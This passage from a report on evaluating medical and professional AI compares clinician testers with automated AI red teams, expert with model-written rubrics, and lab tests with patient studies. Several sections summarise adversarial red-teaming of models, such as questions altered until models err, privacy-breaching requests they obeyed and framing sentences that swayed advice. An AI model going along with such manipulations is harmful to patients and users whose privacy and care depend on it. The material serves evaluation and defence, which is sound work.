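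The newest models that clinicians tested in these exercises, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 fail. Of the failures found, omission has the best evidence of persisting. Models left out a question, a warning or an urgent next step in every exercise from the 2024 workshop onwards, and NOHARM found omissions in more recent models too.

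### The odds of finding a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs once in every 500 ordinary prompts. If the prompts are independent, a session of 376, the size of Stanford's, would miss it with probability (1 − 1/500)³⁷⁶, or about 47%. To cut the chance of missing it to 5%, testers would need about 1,500 prompts.

Now suppose that clinicians know where models are likely to go wrong, so each of their prompts is ten times as likely to trigger the failure. The chance of missing it falls to 0.98³⁷⁶, or 0.05%. Testers also have to recognise the failure when they see it. If *q* is the failure's ordinary frequency, *m* the multiplier from expertise, *d* the chance of recognising the failure and *n* the number of prompts, the chance of missing it altogether is

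(1 − *qmd*)ⁿ

For *q* = 1/500 and *n* = 376, this gives:

| Testers | *m* | *d* | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send ordinary prompts, recognise one failure in five | 1 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Send ordinary prompts, recognise every failure | 1 | 1 | 47% |
| Twice as likely to trigger it, recognise every failure | 2 | 1 | 22% |
| Ten times as likely to trigger it, recognise every failure | 10 | 1 | 0.05% |

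The tenfold multiplier is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual multiplier well. Both early exercises had clinicians work with technical colleagues, so their results can't show what either group would have found alone. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and listed participants' expertise as one of 13 ways they differ. But their experiments used AI attackers and held expertise fixed.

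The multiplier must also vary from one failure to another. Surgeons might be 50 times as likely as engineers to find bad advice about knees but no more likely to find bad advice about breastfeeding. A session is also less likely to find failures if its prompts are similar. If 376 prompts overlap so much that they are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, even testers with the tenfold advantage would miss the failure 13% of the time.

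### What automated red teams find, and at what cost

Pan and colleagues built a system that uses AI agents to attack models. For one test, they took 100 examination questions that each model had answered correctly. An agent then altered each question for up to five rounds, stopping once the model got a version wrong. It could add an irrelevant story, change a patient's temperature to an impossible 48 °C or ask which treatment was *not* the best. The models eventually failed on 94% of the questions.

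This figure sounds worse than it is, because the agent had several attempts. A model that answered 57% of altered questions correctly would fail at least once in five independent rounds 94% of the time (1 − 0.57⁵). Some of the changes resemble exam tricks more than clinical work, although a mistyped temperature could easily turn up in a real record.

The privacy test is closer to ordinary use. It has 81 requests, much like the letter in the lobby, that a model can't fulfill without breaching privacy rules. Models complied with 86% of them even before any attack. In another test, adding one sentence to a case, such as a senior colleague's opinion, changed the models' recommendations 81% of the time. Clinicians at a workshop could find either weakness, but they couldn't test for it hundreds of times on 15 models.

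In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, an earlier version of the paper, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) put the cost at $8–12 per 100 altered questions, $10 for 415 bias cases and $5 for the 81 privacy cases, or between about 2 and 12 cents per item. The 2024 workshop took about 92 person-hours to produce 32 reports, or nearly three hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, each report would have cost almost $290.

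But the automated system relied on a lot of work by clinicians that these prices appear to leave out. Three clinicians wrote 111 of the bias cases, physicians screened the other 304, and the hallucination prompts came from the Stanford exercise. Physicians also checked samples of the altered questions and found that up to 14% of one type were invalid.

Cheap prompts can make up for a lack of expertise in steering. With the figures above, 3,760 ordinary prompts would give about the same odds as 376 from clinicians with a tenfold advantage, and at ten cents each they would cost $376. But if an automated grader always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, such as a sympathetic reply with a missing safety step, *d* is zero and no number of prompts will reveal the problem.

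People also decide what an automated red team looks for. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks that differed only in their instructions and target model. More attacks succeeded when the instructions gave examples of harm, and fewer did when they defined the harm. An agent told to look for privacy breaches is unlikely to discover that a model recommends the wrong operation.

Clinicians are therefore best placed to find a new kind of failure, and automated systems are best placed to measure how common it is. Similarly, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Anthropic describes red-teaming in general as a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

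Many of those comparing the two methods have a stake in the answer. Google would save time and money if automated graders could do more of the work, and its employees' framework calls such graders essential. Feier and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI, and conclude that credible testing needs both automation and clinicians. Pan and colleagues want every model update to trigger a run of their system. Clinicians gain influence, and perhaps paid work, if developers accept that only clinicians can find certain failures. None of these studies gave both methods the same model and budget and then asked independent clinicians to judge what each had found.

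## How much depends on tacit workplace knowledge

Clinicians may be good at finding new kinds of failure because they have learned things at work that nobody has written down. If so, an AI developer can't replace them with textbooks or a stronger model. But if most of what they contribute is already published, a developer could find it too, given enough time.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and called this tacit knowledge. For example, people recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow.

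In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realize anyone needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and depends on its shared sense of what is acceptable. Collins gives the example of baking, where machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how much the finished product can vary and still be good enough.

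Collins thought that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that there was no foreseeable way to spell out collective knowledge. He wrote this before large language models existed and allowed that someone might one day find a way.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge look the same from the outside, because the only way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has it. Collins first noticed this among scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they had to learn in person turned out to be relational, meaning that it could have been put into words but hadn't been. AI developers who learn something only by talking to a nurse could easily conclude that it was impossible to write down, when nobody had asked her about it before.

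Somatic knowledge matters less in most of the tests in this report because they consist of text. By the time a chatbot receives a report that a child is pale and wheezing, a person has already looked at the child and listened to the breathing.

### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is how the people who write procedures think a job gets done, from work-as-done, which is what happens on the ward or in the office. Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, looked for differences between the two in draft guidelines for two intensive care units. They broke each guideline into activities and asked what each required, what it produced and which other activities depended on it.

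The Danish guideline covered moving patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward. It called for a meeting at short notice between a doctor and a nurse from each department, and many later steps depended on it. After an hour and a half of mapping the process, the clinicians decided the meeting was unrealistic. They also saw that no step served the guideline's main purpose, which was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move.

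If a benchmark used the draft guideline as its answer key, a chatbot that repeated the guideline word for word would get full marks for advice the staff could not carry out.

The Australian guideline set rules for cancelling or adding planned operations as intensive care filled up. One researcher, working from the written document alone, found that some steps led nowhere and others were missing, including one for releasing beds when the unit had room. Senior staff then helped fill the gaps. An outsider can therefore find such faults by reading a procedure closely, but in the Danish case it took staff to recognise that a step that made sense on paper would not happen.

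According to *Navigating safety in practice*, medication regulations for home care in Norway tend to be written as if information is available and staff can finish a task without interruption. In practice, staff deal with interruptions, delays and frequent changes to prescriptions. A realistic test could give the model an out-of-date medication list and see whether it asks for a newer one.

The way staff actually do their work isn't always better than the written procedure. Staff often respond to unworkable rules with workarounds, but according to *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses, these workarounds can add to the complexity the rules were supposed to reduce.

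### Four kinds of practitioner knowledge

For an evaluation, it helps to sort what practitioners know by how someone else could get hold of it:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How it could enter a test |
|---|---|---|
| Published but overlooked | Medicine: ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of a dehydrated child | A criterion that requires the warning, based on a drug reference |
| Written down but not public | Casework: a state benefits agency keeps its policy memos behind a password | The agency shares the memos with the people who write the answer key |
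| Sayable when someone asks | Teaching: pupils may say "that makes sense" to end an explanation they haven't followed | A simulated pupil says it, and a criterion requires the tutor to check with a new problem |
| Not sayable | Law: a partner senses that a letter will antagonise the other side but can't say which sentence does it | Several partners choose between pairs of letters, without a rubric |

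Published knowledge, such as the drug reference, isn't tacit, although it may seem so to a developer who hasn't read it. The agency's memos and the teacher's observation are relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Only the partner's reaction to the letter is tacit in the strong sense, and it may not stay that way, because the partner might be able to answer a colleague who asked which sentence to cut first.

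### What an outsider could have found

One way to judge how much depends on experience is to ask whether an outsider with the right documents and enough time would have found each reported failure.

Most of the failures in the earlier sections pass this test. Medical references cover swallowed button batteries, heart attacks that don't yet show on an ECG, and sciatica, for which GPT-4o proposed a knee replacement. Published rules determine whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get food assistance in Texas. Anyone who reads the case cited in a legal memo can see that it was about deposits, not repairs. Even the password-protected memos pass if the outsider has a copy, so catching errors about them requires access more than experience.

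Most of the failures that don't pass are matters of degree. No document specifies how much help was too much for a particular pupil in TutorMoments, or how harmful an omission would be for a particular NOHARM patient. These judgements resemble the baker's. NOHARM's physicians usually gave similar ratings, so the judgements aren't necessarily matters of taste.

The outsider test has two weaknesses, and both make experience look less important than it is. First, published failures are ones that somebody could put into words, so the record leaves out failures that practitioners sensed but couldn't describe. Second, "enough time" can mean a very long search. If a benefits manual has 400 rules, there are 79,800 pairs that might interact. An experienced caseworker may know which few dozen cause trouble every week. An outsider could find the same cases eventually, but probably not before the model's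 release.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of the outsider's approach. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The developers drafted marking criteria from "best practices" they found online, but decided the criteria were too generic. They then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts.

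The experts clarified the wording of the criteria and made them more descriptive, but didn't restructure them, even after trying the chatbot themselves. One developer guessed that expert input would raise the criteria from six out of ten to about nine, but nobody measured the difference. The edits may have been small because the online material already covered most of what mattered. The workshops may also have been a poor way to draw out what that material missed, because the experts couldn't see how changing the wording would affect the automated grader's scores.

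The team had wanted to record real consultations, which might have revealed habits the consultants would never think to mention. It dropped the plan because recording could have changed the conversations and damaged instructors' trust. Some relational knowledge may stay out of tests for reasons like these, even though it could be put into words.

### The argument over rubrics

The argument that tacit knowledge is decisive goes like this:

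1. Experienced practitioners can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work in cases where outsiders can't.
2. They do this partly with knowledge that they can't put into words.
3. Outsiders can't get that knowledge from documents, so their tests leave out the cases and criteria that depend on it.
4. Some serious failures appear only in those cases or under those criteria.
5. Practitioners' tests therefore catch serious failures that no developer's test could.

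The strongest argument against tacit knowledge helping a rubric catch failures is that a rubric contains only what its writer can put into words. Once a nurse writes that a reply must mention dehydration, that knowledge is explicit, and anyone can read or copy it. If she can't put something into words, her rubric can't catch failures that depend on it. And if every criterion is an ordinary sentence, a model trained on most of the medical literature might have written it.

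The reply is right about the finished rubric, but it doesn't show that someone else could have written it. Collins sees no puzzle in knowledge being tacit at one moment and explicit at another. Before the nurse wrote her criterion, a developer might not have known there was anything to ask about. Once she has written it, a developer can use it, so the reply does rule out the strong conclusion that no developer's test could ever catch these failures. It would take experiments to find out whether a model could have supplied the criterion without her.

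### Rubrics written by models and by experts

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then edited its answers to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. If that rubric covered what physicians wanted, the edited answers should also meet more of the physicians' criteria than the originals.

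Edits based on rubrics by Claude Opus 5 recovered only 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. For the other two rubric writers, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

The model-written rubrics were much better at detecting damage. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every criterion in those rubrics, the answers also failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Models and physicians therefore seem to agree on much of what is good in an answer, but not on what is missing from it. This disagreement matters because physicians' rubrics seem best at exposing omissions.

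This doesn't prove that physicians have knowledge the models lack. Editing the answers to meet the physicians' criteria also did little to raise the answers' scores on the model-written rubrics, so each set of criteria rewarded additions that the other left out, whether by oversight or because they were judged unimportant. The study also had no second physician's rubric for comparison, and two physicians might share few criteria.

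Models did somewhat better in *Rubricon*, which used GPT-5.1 to write and refine rubrics, then ranked answers from eight other models with them. The rankings correlated at 0.388 with those from physicians' rubrics on health questions, and at 0.516 with those from experts' rubrics in finance and law. GPT-5.1 had some expert help, since it was given a physician's sample answer or an expert's written reasoning for each task. The paper recommends that human experts always review the rubrics.

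Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these rubrics raised its score on physicians' criteria by 20.5%. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Terra makes sense if a model-written rubric mostly lists things that a strong model would include anyway, because a weak model would then have much more to learn from it.

Workplace knowledge can't fully explain what models leave out, because a similar gap appears on tasks that involve no workplace. *RubricBench* consists mainly of general chat, coding and science questions, and graders picked the better of two answers more reliably with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate, while the model-written one checked the arithmetic and passed an answer that assumed 3%.

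Noticing that the interest rate is missing takes no professional knowledge. The builders picked pairs in which the worse answer looked impressive, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Still, models seem to be generally bad at spotting what a request leaves unsaid, which may account for part of the gap on HealthBench. *RubricRAG* found that models write better rubrics after seeing experts' rubrics for similar questions. The same weakness could help explain this, since the examples show models which omissions to look for.

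The best result for models comes from medical notes. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested software that turns recorded appointments into updates to a patient's chart. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 each wrote a rubric, and an automated grader used the rubrics to rank ten notes. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs of notes.

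| Versions of the software | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

By the end, o3 agreed with a clinician at least as well as another clinician did, and its rubrics cost about $0.02 each instead of $29.50. But roughly two-thirds of the change came from the clinicians agreeing less with each other. As the software improved, most notes scored close to the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. Shah and colleagues also credit improvement in o3's rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so apparently the notes changed rather than the rubrics.

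The task also suits a model unusually well. A rubric for a note mostly checks whether the note records what people said, and o3 had the transcript. The result is good evidence that a model can write useful criteria when it has all the information it needs, but little evidence about cases where only a caseworker knows the important facts. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, paid for the study.

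### Recognising a bad output before stating the rule

Practitioners can often recognize a bad output before they can say which rule it breaks. The reply about explicit rubrics doesn't apply to this ability, because a test can record a verdict without a rule. For example, a physician can mark an answer as unsafe, or a lawyer can choose the better of two memos, without giving a reason.

Shah and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence. Before writing a rubric, each clinician compared three to five notes and picked the best and the worst. The researchers then checked whether the rubric ranked those two notes the same way. It passed only if the lowest of three scores for the best note was higher than the highest of three scores for the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed. The rest did not reliably reproduce the clinician's own preference.

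Tacit knowledge is only one possible reason why a rubric might fail. The grader may have misread sound criteria, or the notes may have been almost equally good. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Another clinician could apply the failed rubrics by hand. If the preferred note then ranked first, the grader was at fault; otherwise, the rubric had left out whatever its author was responding to. The clinicians said that patients' emotions were among the hardest things to turn into criteria, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. But they also named recording treatment plans and who said what, which sound much easier to spell out.

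Recognising a failure before being able to explain it is not unique to the professions. Software developers who were checking tweets also discovered their criteria as they marked. Practitioners' advantage is that they can recognise failures other people would accept.

Interviewers can help experts turn their judgements of particular answers into general rules. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) at Forum AI show experts AI-written answers and ask what they noticed, what they compared each answer with and what would have changed their judgement. The approach comes from cognitive task analysis, a way of studying how experts make decisions. The team has tried the resulting standards on AI answers about the news, but not yet on medicine or law.

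One standard sorts the sources an answer cites into six types and flags outlets under state control. It flags RT but not the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent. An automated judge built on this standard agreed closely with experts about which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79. Judges that two coding agents built without expert help agreed much less closely, with a kappa of 0.30 for Codex's and 0.03 for Claude Code's.

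Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that experts make tacit distinctions that are hard to infer from examples. But the comparison used the experts' own definition of a bad source, which the agents had not received. The expert-guided judge had also been adjusted to match experts' labels. A fairer comparison would give the agents only the written definition. If they then did as well, the experts' knowledge was the kind people can state when asked.

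A feeling that something is wrong may also rest on cues that people can list. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* describes a study in which 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections and recorded whether they had such a feeling. It was more common when parents reported severe illness, or when the child was pale, was breathing fast or had crackles in the chest. A benchmark could include all of these details in a written case. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling did not predict whether the child would return with a worse illness.

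*A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* reports another study in which the feeling did add something. Acting on it could have caught two of six seriously ill children whom doctors would otherwise have missed, but with 44 false alarms. Having 22 false alarms for each child caught may be acceptable in a doctor's surgery. A practitioner's unexplained objection to a benchmark output is also worth recording, because it may point to a failure that would otherwise be missed, but other practitioners should review the output before it counts as a failure.

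## What practitioner-designed evaluations miss

Practitioners see a service only from their own side. A doctor hears what patients say in the surgery but doesn't see them at home deciding what to type into a chatbot and whether to believe the reply, so tests that doctors write can miss failures on the patient's side.

### Good advice that people couldn't use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants then played the patient. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help, while a control group used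 whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition.

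Information got lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of their conversations with participants, partly because participants left out symptoms. Of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

Second, participants often didn't use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average in their final answers, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

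The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One participant's chatbot correctly advised seeking emergency care, while the other's recommended lying down in a dark room.

Doctors wrote every case and every answer in the study by Bean and colleagues, and models given those cases directly looked excellent at diagnosis. The problem appeared only when members of the public took part. Developers' usual methods missed it too. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results on a scenario were almost unrelated to real people's results on the same scenario. The study is therefore an argument against relying on tests without real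 users, whether practitioners or developers design them.

Practitioners can reply that they know patients leave things out. Andrew Bean said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. A rubric can require a model to do the same. In the earlier study of marking criteria, dietitians asked for follow-up questions when lay users and models did not. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) checks whether models ask key questions first. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients.

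Such criteria address the first loss of information but not the second, because researchers have to observe people's decisions to learn whether they use good advice. Even when people follow advice, it may not help them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a trial with 2,302 UK residents, found that people often acted on GPT-4o's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

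Participants in the Oxford study received £2.25 to imagine having an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. The data also date from autumn 2024. Newer models may ask more questions, but there seems to be no published repeat of the trial that tests whether this helps.

### Which group notices a harm

Some groups report problems far more often than others, even when they read the same answers. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, asked physicians, health-equity specialists and members of the public to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, an early medical model from Google. Bias included stereotypes, advice that was wrong for some groups, and blaming people for things outside their control.

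The preprint, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), gives results for 238 answers that all three groups rated. The last column below is a calculation from its figures:

| Group | People | Ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority flagged | Majority flags expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 11 | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Health-equity specialists | 9 | 22% | 19 | 18 |
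| Members of the public | 262 | 43% | 50 | 57 |

The last column gives the number of answers that would get the same label from at least two of three people by chance, if people in each group called answers "minor bias" or "significant bias" at their group's usual rate, whatever the answers contained. The real counts are close to these chance figures. The groups clearly differ in how readily they report bias, but there is little sign that people in the same group saw it in the same answers. The study's own measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.09 for physicians, 0.12 for the specialists and 0.02 for the public.

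The study doesn't show that the public found 46 biased answers that physicians missed, because Pfohl and colleagues had no independent standard of bias. They suggest that people without expertise may have reported bias out of caution. The gap between professions also depended on the questions. On question sets meant to provoke bias, physicians reported it in 14.1% of answers and the specialists in 12.6%.

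Age made a bigger difference than profession. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people over 65. A developer who recruits "patients" as a single group could get very different results depending on their ages.

A later comparison shows how much an evaluation's results depend on which profession's judgements count as correct. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same level of urgency as physicians to 53.1% of about 1,500 patients, while ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians on 76.1%. The nurses appear less accurate only because the physicians' judgements were treated as correct. If the nurses' judgements had been used instead, the physicians would have scored 53.1%.

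### What the people on the other side might test

Patients would probably care whether a reply makes the next step clear. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests advice on how urgently to seek care and treats clarity for people without clinical training as part of safety. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries about their chatbot use. The questions included how a chatbot affected their emotional state and how its advice differed from their doctor's. Few medical rubrics cover either subject, though both could affect whether a patient follows the advice.

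Less evidence is available for other groups. A benefits claimant might fail the 2,000-word reply about Missouri's deadline because it is too long to read on a phone, or ask whether the agency can see what she typed. A law firm's client might want to know what the next step will cost. Pupils might mark down a tutor for being slow, as students did at Khan Academy, or for withholding an answer the night before a deadline.

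The last example shows why users can't simply replace practitioners. A teacher may be right that withholding the answer helps the pupil. But pupils can judge better than teachers whether they understood a hint, so a test could have teachers decide when a hint is appropriate and pupils decide whether it was clear.

### Who volunteers, and what they might protect

Practitioners' tests often depend on very few people. In the study by Pfohl and colleagues, one physician rated 3,006 items and one health-equity specialist rated 2,783. If each item counts as one rating, those two supplied about a third of the study's 17,099 ratings.

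Practitioners with the time to take part also tend to come from well-resourced workplaces. NOHARM's cases all came from Stanford. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included only four studies, all from high-income countries, and none of the tools used machine learning. A clinic with no laboratory or specialist nearby needs different advice, and that advice may count as incomplete on a test from a teaching hospital.

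Developers can fill some of this gap from documents. Pfohl and colleagues used lists from the World Health Organization and other health bodies to write 106 questions on tropical diseases. Judging the answers is harder, and the researchers call for recruiting specialists who know the places concerned.

Practitioners may also accept practices that their profession is abandoning. Older formulas for estimating kidney function adjust the result if the patient is Black, while the newer, recommended ones don't. When Med-PaLM 2 recommended the older formulas, most of the physicians and specialists did not report bias. Only one of five physicians and one of five specialists flagged an answer that repeated the misconception that Black patients have thicker skin. The raters typically spent about a minute on each item, so they may have been hurried rather than convinced by the old ideas. Either way,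 a benchmark that treated their verdicts as correct would have passed these answers.

Practitioners could plausibly design tests to protect their jobs, but there is little evidence that they do. A lawyer who expects AI to replace junior staff has a reason to write criteria that no model can meet. But AI products matched or beat lawyers on many questions that law firms had supplied, a result that a profession defending itself would not want to publish. Practitioners paid by a developer may have the opposite incentive. A good check would be to have other practitioners do the same tasks and to mark their work without telling the marker who did it. If competent people fail a criterion as often as models do, the criterion is probably too strict.

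### Small tests give poor failure rates

Clinicians can write a case that exposes a serious failure without being able to estimate how common that failure is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Clinicians wrote the study's 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex.

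The 52% comes from only four of those cases, which cover two conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke, and found no such errors in 128 replies. Including those replies would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. Repeating a case 16 times gives a good estimate of how the tool handles that case, but not emergencies in general.

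The format of the answers mattered as well. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original cases to six other models. On the same four emergencies, the results were:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
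| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The free-text replies to the rewritten cases were better than the 50% figure suggests. Every reply counted as an underestimate told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the automated graders chose "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of these free-text replies also made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check, such as a glucose reading, but the test ended before the patient could answer.

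The answer key was also open to dispute. A physician on the team reviewed 15 contested replies and chose an urgency within the key's accepted range for only six. One doubt was whether an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to an emergency department immediately.

Small samples also make models hard to compare. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three recent models severely underestimated urgency in 1, 3 and 5 out of 50 high-risk responses. These differences could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 2% and 10%, a study would need roughly 135 independent high-risk cases per model.

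Developers and academics have the same problem when serious cases are rare. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) used 300 patient messages with labels that no clinician had adjudicated. Only 26 were emergencies, and the leading models made no severe errors. If none of *n* independent cases fails, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

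1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 26, that is 11%. The paper itself calls the result encouraging but not a guarantee of safety.

Small expert tests can still be useful because finding a failure takes far fewer cases than estimating how often it occurs, as the red-teaming calculations showed. Ramaswamy and colleagues' asthma case is worth investigating even if the 52% means little.

Results also go out of date quickly. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 cases. By the time it was published on 27 October, OpenAI and Anthropic had already released successors to both models. The cases should stay useful for longer because medical emergencies change much more slowly than models do, but in evaluations about public benefits, the correct answers also go out of date.

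### What developers' benchmarks do better

Developers are better equipped to rerun a test when a new model comes out. The Oxford team, for example, could run three models on 236 existing MedQA questions without recruiting anyone. Clinicians can also make their tests easier to rerun by publishing their prompts, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, which let another team check the 52% figure.

Fixed tests also let developers compare versions. OpenAI could track the gain on HealthBench Professional from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra because it had the systems to apply the physicians' criteria to each new model. Companies can also compare versions in use. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions from two versions of a public symptom checker, a questionnaire and a chatbot. Users chose which version to try, so differences between the sessions may reflect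 differences between the two groups of users.

The largest advantage of developer-built evaluations is scale. Pfohl and colleagues started with 121 questions whose answers at least one physician had called biased. Med-PaLM 2 generated 120 variations on each, and filtering left 3,558 new questions. People generally reported less bias in answers to these than to human-written questions, so they were individually less effective at revealing bias. The new questions also depended on physicians having found the original failures.

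Marking answers is harder to scale than writing questions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether automated graders could spot medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete. Given one incomplete and one complete answer, the graders would rank them correctly 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians using the graders to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read more than 90% of all answers. A large benchmark that relies on automated graders can therefore miss the same kind of failure thousands of times.

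Developers and security researchers are also better placed to test for deliberate misuse. A nurse who knows how worried parents phrase questions has no particular reason to know how an attacker disguises a request. The thousands of simulated attacks that Feffer and colleagues ran would also be impractical to carry out by hand. Practitioners can still help judge whether the information an attacker obtained is dangerous.

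Developers should also be better at finding faults in the software around a model. If a legal agent's memo leaves out a contract, a lawyer can't tell from the memo whether the agent misjudged the contract or the tool for opening files failed, but an engineer can check the log. In the Oxford study, models sometimes failed to respond before the connection timed out, so the researchers replaced 98 participants. The scores therefore leave out a fault that a real patient would have run into.

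Clinicians can catch some software faults without access to the code. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues described to it a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, and the banner appeared in all 16 replies. When they added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none. A clinician who tried only one version would have concluded that the banner always worked or that it never did. The researchers found the fault by changing one detail and repeating the test, as a software tester would, but only someone with access to the code could find out why the banner disappeared.

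## How laboratories can give practitioners real influence

Practitioners can find a failure, as the clinicians did with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, but the company that makes the system decides what to do about it.

### Who controls the present arrangements

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, documents one form of paid expert work in detail. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. They based each task on real work products, and other experts reviewed it. For 220 of the tasks, experts also compared models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

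OpenAI chose which work to test and left the experts to decide what a realistic task looks like. It picked nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. It left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. These limits make a test easier to run and share, but they exclude much of what a nurse or caseworker does in a day.

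Patwardhan and colleagues say the experts were "well compensated" but give no further detail about pay. The paper's 19 authors are all from OpenAI, and they thank the experts as a group. OpenAI also removed details that could identify who wrote each published task, which protects the experts' privacy but leaves them without public credit.

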